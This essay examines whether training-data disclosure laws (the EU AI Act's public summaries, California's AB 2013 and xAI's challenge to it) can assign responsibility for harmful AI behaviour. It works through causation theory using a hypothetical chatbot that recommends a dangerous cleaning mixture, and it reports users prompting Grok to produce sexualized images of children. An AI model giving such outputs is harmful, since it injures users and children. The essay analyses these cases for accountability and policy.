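# Can Training Data Disclosure Assign Responsibility for Harmful AI Behavior?

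## What responsibility needs and what disclosure provides

Training data disclosure is the release of information about the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It can range from a few paragraphs on a company's website to the complete dataset. The European Union's AI Act and a California statute, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), now require developers, the organizations that train models, to publish a summary of their training data. Supporters of such laws expect them to provide accountability, among other things. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, people want to know where the behavior came from and who is responsible for it.

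It is uncertain how far information about training data can help assign responsibility, because a harmful behavior may have many sources at once. Many people help make a model, and most of them never deal with one another.

### How developers train a model

A large language model generates text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the objective as maximizing the sum of log P(x_t | x_<t) over all positions t in a text, averaged over the whole collection. Here,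 log P(x_t | x_<t) is the logarithm of the probability of token x_t given all the tokens before it.

Training text usually comes from web crawls, books and articles. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FineWeb, a refined web crawl with up to 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes. Training adjusts the same parameters for every text in such a collection, and the paper points out that by default the finished parameters contain no link back to the texts.

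Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. The later stages, together called post-training, shape how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on labeled examples to teach it what a good response looks like. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of examples at thousands to millions. Reinforcement learning then uses a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely than others. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's responses to a prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusts the original model to produce responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. According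 to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies usually repeat these steps, revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. The data behind this stage therefore keep changing.

The reward does not have to come from people. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that for reasoning tasks and agents, a program often checks the outcome, and developers often leave out training on human preferences altogether. The book also explains that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot strengthen one it never makes. A harmful behavior may therefore need both pretraining text that made it possible and a reward that made it common.

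Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model would behave if the parameter updates from one whole training stage had not happened. They define the effect of a stage as the actual model's performance on a given input minus the performance of a hypothetical model that skipped the stage, and they estimate this difference without retraining. (Training data attribution methods address a similar question about single training items.) The answer identifies a stage but not a person, and several organizations may be involved in one stage.

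### The chain of actors

The chain begins with authors, including novelists, journalists and anyone who has posted on a forum. Websites host what they write and sometimes license it. Other organizations collect it with crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, and dataset curators select, filter and package the result. Annotators label examples, write sample answers and rank outputs, often through a data vendor such as Scale AI. The developer decides what to combine, how to train and when to release. A deployer builds the model into a product, such as a customer service assistant, and users supply the prompts.

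Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart these relationships in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting from 36 model developers, they collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, including news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract every relationship the documents describe. The resulting network has about 9,700 actors. This is an undercount because the map covers organizations, not individual authors and annotators, and because public documents do not mention private deals.

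The chain also has loops. An organization may supply one partner and depend on another, and user data flow back to improve upstream models. Developers increasingly train on text that other models generated, and Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this adds a second layer of unknown sources beneath the first. A dataset has no fixed place in the chain, because one developer may fine-tune on data that another used for pretraining.

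### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this kind of difficulty in government as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the institution as a whole, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He thought it better to examine what each person caused and willed, and which excuses hold.

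Later, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson gave some advice on how to do that. Whether investigators find someone responsible can depend on how they describe the harm. They may find no individual who caused the environmental damage of a massive oil spill, but they may well find someone who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Thompson also argues that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen a subordinate's particular lapse, because certain patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. Still, he concedes that the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults, even after everyone has received the blame they deserve.

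Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits it for systems that learn from data. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that the problem has since changed. The people Nissenbaum described mostly worked for one organization, or for a vendor that assembled other people's components into its own product. In an algorithmic supply chain, several organizations work together through flows of data, each controlling its own part. They may not know of one another or have decided to pursue a common outcome, and typically nobody controls the whole chain. A bias in one company's model passes into every application built on it, and the companies downstream may struggle to find out where the bias arose. Cobbe and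 colleagues call the limit of what each company can see the "accountability horizon".

They accept that some actors are far more central than others and that a single organization may still be the right one to hold to account. But they mainly discuss companies that rent out AI models as cloud services, where contracts connect each link in the supply chain to the next. Training data adds contributors further upstream, with looser ties. A person whose forum post ends up in a web crawl usually has no agreement with the developer and doesn't know the developer exists.

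### Cause, fault and allocation

In ordinary speech, "responsible" has several meanings, and much confusion about AI and accountability comes from conflating them. Thompson's usual criterion includes two of them. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions are a cause of it, and insofar as they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson distinguishes this from accountability, which means having to answer for the outcome or bear sanctions for it. We can call these three meanings cause, fault and allocation.

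In a hypothetical case, a chatbot in a household advice app tells a user to mix two cleaning products, and the mixture harms the user. The chatbot's developer had trained it on forum posts that recommended the mixture as a joke. Cause concerns whether the chatbot would have given the advice without the posts, or without some later step in training. Fault concerns what people knew or should have prevented. For example, should the developer have screened for such jokes, and did the deployer test the app before releasing it to the public? Allocation concerns who compensates the user, and how much they pay.

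Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The people who posted the jokes may be part of the cause and still be blameless, since they wrote for readers who understood them. A developer may be careless about screening even though the advice came from somewhere else. Allocation has its own rules. Under joint and several liability, a standard doctrine of American tort law, an injured person can recover the whole loss from one wrongdoer if the other has no money. Cobbe and colleagues report that the EU's Court of Justice has held, in data protection law, that several parties can each be answerable for one chain of processing, though generally only for the parts they actually influence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, which makes cause and fault two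 considerations among others.

### But-for causes and diffuse causes

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well for a single faulty brake, but badly when a harm has more causes than were necessary to produce it.

Suppose that the training data contain 1,000 similar posts recommending the cleaning mixture, and that the chatbot gives the advice if the data contain at least 600 of them. Removing any one post leaves 999, so the chatbot still gives the advice. No single post is therefore a but-for cause, although the posts together produced the behavior. The posts are a diffuse cause, meaning one that consists of many items, none of which changes the outcome when removed alone.

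Legal theorists have a test for such cases, under which an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Any 600 of the posts are enough to produce the behavior, and 599 are not, so each post is a necessary element of some sufficient set and counts as a cause. This result is closer to intuition, but the test treats one post among 1,000 the same as one post among 600.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) offers a measure that distinguishes these situations. In its election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters' votes was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was decisive, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused the victory. The measure therefore counts how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given item. If the smallest such number is k, the item's degree of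 responsibility is 1/(k+1), and an item that is not a cause has degree 0. At 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before one vote decides the election, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, nobody has to switch, so each of the six supporters has degree 1.

A post becomes decisive only after 400 others are removed, leaving exactly 600. Removing that post then brings the number to 599, and the advice disappears. So k is 400, and each post has a degree of responsibility of 1/401, or about 0.0025. If the data had contained exactly 600 posts from the start, each would have had a degree of 1.

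The calculation takes the threshold of 600 as given. Chockler and Halpern assume that all the relevant facts, and how the world works, are known. For a real model, someone would have to find the threshold, for instance by training models on different numbers of posts. A sharp threshold is also a simplification, because a behavior may well become gradually more frequent as posts are added.

A degree of responsibility of 1/401 is not a share of the blame or the damages, because the degrees do not add up to 1. A thousand posts at 1/401 come to about 2.5, and six hundred posts at 1 come to 600. The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. In a later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes two voters who support the same candidate, one with 1,000 votes that he may split and one with a single vote. The voter with the single vote still gets a degree of 1/2.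 Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as attaching weights to the items or using 1/2^k in place of 1/(k+1). With k at 400, 1/2^k would make each post's responsibility negligible. The example does not show which formula is right.

Another difficulty is that the degree of responsibility depends on what is counted. Suppose that the 1,000 posts came from three forums, which supplied 450, 300 and 250 of them, and that a curator could only include or exclude a whole forum. Without the largest forum, 550 posts remain, fewer than the threshold, so that forum is a but-for cause with degree 1. Each of the smaller forums becomes decisive only once the other has been removed, so each has degree 1/2. If one curator supplied all the posts, the curator's decision also has degree 1. The facts are the same in each version, but the unit has changed. Halpern regards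 this dependence on the model as a merit because it makes explicit what people in court argue about anyway. Before a dataset can be used to assign responsibility, somebody must therefore decide whether to compare posts, forums or decisions.

Above all, the measure leaves out fault, which Chockler and Halpern treat separately as blame. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected before acting. It is calculated by multiplying the degree of responsibility in each situation the agent considered possible by that situation's probability, then adding up the results. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the curator thought there was a 5% chance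 that the package would produce harmful advice, the curator's degree of blame is 0.05. If published warnings should have led the curator to put the chance at 80%, it is 0.8 by that standard. Which figure counts depends on whether one asks what the curator believed or what a careful curator would have believed. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that even blame in this sense takes no account of intentions or of the alternatives open to the agent, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure of responsibility.

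### Levels of disclosure

Answering these questions requires information, and "transparency" can refer to different kinds. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort these kinds by what the developer hands over. Level 1 is documents about the data, and level 2 is access to the data themselves. The right-hand column lists the legal requirements they identified as of January 2026.

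| Level | What the developer releases | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, kinds of source, synthetic data, personal information, copyrighted content, cleaning and filtering | AB 2013 for all of these; the AI Act for personal information and processing; the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for processing |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How and from whom the data came, consent, licenses, vendors, contracts, data workers, provenance | AB 2013 and the AI Act for collection; AB 2013 for licenses; the GDPR for consent |
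| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | No current policy |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples, some of the datasets, or the prompts behind synthetic data | The EU's Digital Services Act, for partial access |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more parts of development | None identified |

Provenance, in the second row, is the record of where data came from, who made them, under what terms, and how they changed. The public summaries under the AI Act and AB 2013 belong to level 1.

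The levels would reveal different amounts about the thousand posts. Dataset information might list "forum discussions" as a source. Supply chain information might include when the developer collected the posts and under which license. With membership access, someone who already had one of the posts could ask whether it was in the data. A random 1% sample would contain about ten of them, which someone could find if they knew what to look for, and full access would allow a count. But full access does not necessarily include everything above it in the table. Shen and colleagues say that it includes dataset information, membership and samples, but they do not name supply chain information there, and a file of text need not record who labeled it or what they earned.

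Whether an item counts as a member of the training data depends on what counts as the same item. An inspector who searches for an exact string will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a copy with a few typing errors. An inspector could also infer membership where there is none, since Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed a passage word for word although it was not in the training data. Outsiders can hardly check Level 1. Questioning a model cannot establish whether the people in the data gave their consent, or whether the developer reported the annotators' pay correctly.

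Shen and colleagues doubt that people can learn enough about harmful behavior from the training data alone. A developer can train on a lopsided dataset and correct for it by giving some items more weight, so a representative dataset is, in their words, "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. Some of this weighting happens while the developer prepares the data and could be included in a description of that processing. The rest is part of the training algorithm's design, which is not covered by any transparency requirement they examined.

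## The European Union's public summaries of training data

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. General-purpose models are those that can perform a wide range of tasks. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers of free and open-source models must also publish a summary, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

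### What the summaries are for

According to Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help parties with "legitimate interests", such as copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) adds other uses. The summaries may help people assert their data protection rights, and companies that build on a model can consider whether its data are diverse enough to avoid discrimination. Users may learn whether a company trains on data about them. Researchers could study a model's limitations and the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used".

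Research of this kind comes closest to the question of responsibility for harmful outputs. The Commission also requires developers to describe how they removed illegal content, because a model might otherwise reproduce it at scale. But these passages concern studying and preventing harm, and neither the recital nor the notice mentions determining who is responsible after a model causes it. The rights they refer to mostly require less information than that would. A novelist enforcing a copyright needs to know whether the developer copied the novel, while someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice needs to know how the training data affected that advice and what the developer knew about the data.

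In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that such laws can provide the accountability their supporters expect, because knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why its makers chose those contents. For instance, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they collect first. Such choices can overrepresent older, well-linked, English-language sources. This objection mainly concerns fault, because whether a developer chose its data carelessly depends on its reasons and the alternatives it had, which a list of contents doesn't include.

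### The template

The Commission published the template in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. It applies to every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment. It does not apply to documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. The Commission acknowledges that such documents may significantly influence the output.

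| Part of the template | What the developer must report | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Types and size of data | One of three size ranges each for text, images, audio and video; kinds of content; languages; latest date of collection | The exact size and the share of each source |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
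| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licenses from rightsholders, and for which types of data | The licensors, the works and the terms |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main datasets if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behavior; the period; the kinds of website; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | All other domains, and the individual pages |
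| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services | The amount, and how it chose the data |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated the data | The prompts and the amount |
| Other data | A description in words, for example of data that people labeled for the developer | The annotators, the vendors and their instructions |
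| Processing | How it respected copyright holders' opt-outs; a general description of how it removed illegal content | Details of the filters, and selection for other purposes, such as making the model more capable |

The size ranges are wide. For text, the developer ticks a box for less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so the largest collection in the middle range is 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The developer has to name only large public datasets, defined as those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of their type that it used. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could use a dataset of 300 billion tokens without naming it.

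If each of the thousand joke posts that taught a chatbot to recommend a dangerous cleaning mixture is 100 tokens long, together they come to 100,000 tokens, less than one part in 100 million of a collection in the top range. If the developer crawled the forum that hosted them, and the forum is among the top 10% of domains, its name should be on the list. (Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.) But if the developer got the posts from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, they belong under public datasets, where the developer has to name Common Crawl but not the websites in it. The 10% rule seems to mean a tenth of the domains by number, ranked by how much content the developer took from each, but MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the rule's scope.

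The template requires especially little detail about post-training. Developers report human feedback for reinforcement learning under "other data", where a description in words is enough, and there is no field for the reward signal. If the chatbot gave the dangerous advice because annotators preferred confident answers to cautious ones, the developer could complete every field correctly without mentioning that preference.

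One rule does help readers see which company was responsible for which data. If a company modifies another company's model so much that the law treats it as the provider of a new one, its summary covers only the data it added. The summary must also name the original model and link to that model's summary, if there is one. If the original model gives safe advice and the modified one does not, the added data are an obvious place to look for the cause. The summaries wouldn't reveal this difference, so the reader would have to test both models. Changes other than the data, such as a new reward, could also explain it.

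### Trade secrets and the case for less detail

The Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources or a list of works, because it wanted to protect sensitive information about sources and about exactly how developers curate data and train models. Under Recital 107, a summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope instead of "technically detailed", with due account of trade secrets. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Developers can voluntarily publish more, and the Commission recommends that they tell rightsholders on request whether they crawled a domain that the summary does not list.

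How much developers must report also depends on the source of the data. They must give more detail about public datasets, because these are public anyway, and very little about licensed data, because the rightsholders already know about the deals they signed. Such limited disclosure makes sense for a publisher that sold its archive, but it doesn't help a person whom the model later harms, because that person wasn't a party to the licenses.

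Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the template, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for replacing them with broad ranges. Precise figures would not have revealed which data caused a particular behavior. They would have helped researchers build a similar collection and test the effect of removing one part, but they would also have helped competitors copy the original. Trade secrecy is therefore a reasonable argument against publishing the figures, but a much weaker one against giving them to a regulator that keeps them confidential.

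### What regulators can request

The AI Act does give regulators confidential access to information about training. Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI require developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must cover where the data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. It must also describe the main design choices in training, the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimize for. Such facts bear on fault, and the public summary contains few of them. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so for many of them the public summary is the main document the Act requires about their data.

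Besides reading the public summaries, the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). Martino Lena thinks that access alone is not enough. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. An investigator who has the test results may still not know why the developer considered them good enough.

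None of this gives an injured person a right to read the file. They would normally have to ask a court to order disclosure, for example under the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

Developers must publish a summary for any model that enters the market on or after 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. If they cannot recover some of the information despite their best efforts, or if recovering it would take disproportionate effort, they must state what is missing and why. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially.

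The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the disclosure rules, so no one has to show that the data harmed anybody. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not verify the training data work by work.

### The first grades

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave contact details. An evaluator scores each check as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), then multiplies the score by a weight for the check's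 importance.

Each check assesses one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to reflect whether readers could act on the information. The evaluator averages the scores within each section of the summary, then across sections, and converts the two final scores into letter grades from A to F.

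In January 2026 they found only four summaries, none from the best-known companies. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, though they weren't sure Microsoft meant it as a public summary. The best grades, A for transparency and A+ for usefulness, went to the summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The Phi-4 document got a D and an F. Where it should have stated whether Microsoft had used public data, it stated that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

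Bria AI got a B+ and an A for a model trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. A good grade therefore means that the developer filled in the template well, but readers may still learn little about the data. Developers also lose points for leaving optional fields empty, so a bad grade does not prove that they broke the law. The evaluators set the weights by their own judgment. They did not compare the summaries with the training data, so even the score for "correctness" does not confirm that a summary is true.

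Many more developers published summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By the lab's preliminary count, another 20 models should have had a summary and did not, though this number depends on how one reads the rules. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledges that OpenAI may not need a second one if Sol is based on Luna and does not differ significantly. Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax.

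No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Most reported using Common Crawl, but not which version. Common Crawl's archive grows with each crawl, so without the version nobody can look up which pages the developer might have used. The lab also criticized vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content. Someone investigating a harmful output needs to know whether the company did use them for that model. Google published one document for a family of models even though, according to the lab, it had trained them in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important differences.

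These omissions matter more for assigning responsibility than the average grade does. An investigator could find and examine the data from a dataset's name and version, or from a website's address, but not from a general statement about "publicly available sources."

### Replies and first enforcement steps

Developers had been slow to respond. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January 2026 report by the news outlet Euractiv, in which Google and OpenAI said they were still working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not respond. Blankvoort and colleagues also invited the four developers with published summaries to discuss their grades. Only the Apertus team had replied at the time of writing. It agreed about the problems and planned to take them into account in its next summary.

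Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had been contacted.

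A company that ignores such a request may get a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer. Euractiv reported requests for information, but no fine and no decision that any published summary was inadequate. Separately, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor their models after release. These questions are more relevant to fault for harmful behavior than the copyright questions, but they are not about the summaries.

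The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. A whistleblower could be a better source on fault than any summary, since an employee may know what the developer noticed in its data and decided to ignore. In September the Commission opened a consultation that includes the use of copyrighted content in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Most of the work on training data so far has served the main purpose in Recital 107, which is to help rightsholders.

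### What an investigator could learn about Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok shows how far a summary might take an investigation. Around the beginning of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualized images of children. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok does not mention removing child sexual abuse material from the training data, or any other relevant measure. Suppose that an investigator has one of the images and this summary.

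The investigator would first have to check that the summary covers the model that made the image, because a chatbot may use one model for text and another for pictures. If the summary does cover that model, the description may be missing because xAI removed nothing, because it removed abuse material without reporting it, or because it thought its data were unlikely to contain any. In the last case, the template does not clearly call for removal measures, since it describes them as advisable where illegal content is likely. The investigator could not tell from the summary which explanation is right, but would have good reason to ask.

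The answer could matter for fault. If xAI knew that its sources might contain abuse material and screened none of them, that would be evidence of carelessness. Leaving out the description may also breach Article 53(1)(d), but that would be a fault in reporting, which xAI could commit even if it had screened its data thoroughly.

Proof that xAI had not screened the data would still not show what caused the image. Unscreened data may contain no abuse material. Even if it does contain some, the model might have produced the image without it, because an image model can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. In that case, the illegal images would not be a but-for cause, since removing them all would not have prevented the output. The user may also have uploaded a photograph of a real child and asked Grok to alter it. The template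 does not cover such uploads or the safeguards that block harmful requests. xAI could be at fault for weak safeguards whatever was in the training data.

The summary helps assign responsibility mainly by telling the investigator whom to contact, since it must identify the developer and, if the developer is based outside the EU, its representative there. A summary that named a public dataset would also lead the investigator to the people who curated it, but would not show how much their data had contributed. It would probably not name vendors or annotators, and it would not identify the user who asked for the image.

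A better summary would give the name, version and link of each large public dataset, so that specialists could search those datasets for known abuse images. The AI Office could also ask xAI for its filtering records and test the model itself. If the specialists found such images, the investigator would know that the datasets contained them and might learn whether xAI had tried to remove them. Someone would still have to estimate how Grok would have behaved without the images to find out whether they affected its behavior.

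## California's disclosure law and the xAI lawsuit

California's legislature gave developers more freedom than the European Commission did in how they describe their training data. AB 2013, signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation about a generative AI system's training data on their websites before making the system publicly available to Californians. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, but there is no template, and the statute does not define "high-level".

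### What AB 2013 requires

The summary must cover at least twelve topics.

| Subject | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Origin | (1) The sources or owners of the datasets; (2) whether it bought or licensed them; (3) when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting |
| Contents | (4) The number of data points; (5) their types; (6) whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent; (7) whether they include personal information; (8) whether they include aggregate consumer information |
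| Use | (9) How the datasets serve the system's purpose; (10) whether and why it cleaned or changed them; (11) when it first used them; (12) whether it used synthetic data |

Developers can report the number of data points as a range. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the law covers data used for testing, validation and fine-tuning as well as the main training. The twelve topics that developers must address do not include the reward signal.

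*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law applies to free and paid systems released since the start of 2022, and again whenever an update materially changes how a system works. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies, but it does not exempt small companies or models that anyone can download. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* explains that "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers it to the public therefore has to publish a summary too, but a vendor that only supplied the labels does not.

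Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, said consumers could use the information to "compare competing systems and services" (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). A Senate committee also expected it to help people identify biases and address "hallucinations and other problematic outputs". Neither purpose is to assign responsibility for such outputs.

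The bill became less demanding as it moved through the legislature. According to Shen and colleagues, opponents objected to unclear terms and weak protection for trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of exact counts, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI.

AB 2013 sets no penalties and names no agency to enforce it. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue under that law, but only for an injunction or restitution, and only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money. Someone injured by a chatbot's advice would therefore have to show that the missing disclosure caused a financial loss, which is much harder than showing that the advice did.

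### What the developers posted

OpenAI posted a short statement about its systems as a group. It divides the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection. It also mentions steps to reduce the amount of personal information. xAI posted a document on 30 December 2025, one day after suing to block the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company described this as a high-level disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. xAI's document also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. The two companies described their sources in much the same way, although OpenAI had not challenged the law.

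Google covered all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, with one brief statement. Of the documents Shen and colleagues examined, Anthropic's was the most detailed and included some information about how the company acquired and processed its data. Shen and colleagues concluded that even Anthropic's document was too general to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

These summaries would do little to help the injured user in the cleaning-mixture example. If the developer had posted a statement like OpenAI's, the thousand joke posts would fall under "public material", along with much of the web, and the statement would not show whether they affected the answer. A specific statement about cleaning the data could matter for fault, because if the developer had written that it removed dangerous household advice, the user's lawyer could ask for proof. The first topic, "sources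 or owners", might have led the developer to identify the forum, giving the user someone else to question about the loss, but the broad category would not identify anyone.

### xAI's claims and the March ruling

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. The ruling did not declare the law constitutional. As Loring (2026) points out, it held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

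The trade secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, so xAI had to show that the law would force it to reveal some. PPC Land reports that Bernal found the complaint too abstract. xAI conceded that many companies' datasets overlap and argued that the differences are valuable, but it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, so xAI may do better with specific evidence.

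xAI argued that the statute is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He did not decide whether a developer must also report on other companies' systems that it builds into its own, because xAI had not alleged that it uses any. That question matters for tracing a harm through several companies.

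The speech claim came closest to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and courts apply one of three tests depending on the kind of speech. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, the state must have a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, applies to required disclosures of purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. The requirement must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

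Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which model to use, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He rejected xAI's argument that consumers could learn nothing useful from them. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely, and the record had little evidence on whether the law goes further than necessary.

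Whether consumers can use the summaries is partly a factual question, and the first summaries are weak evidence for the state's position that they can. A customer choosing between Grok and ChatGPT would find similar broad categories in both summaries. Shen and colleagues add that if every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can, a customer who dislikes the practice may have no alternative. But a plain "yes" could still be useful to a business that needs to know whether a model learned from personal data.

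### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. California's brief in July described the summaries as "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The state argues that they help people compare systems and judge where a system's biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

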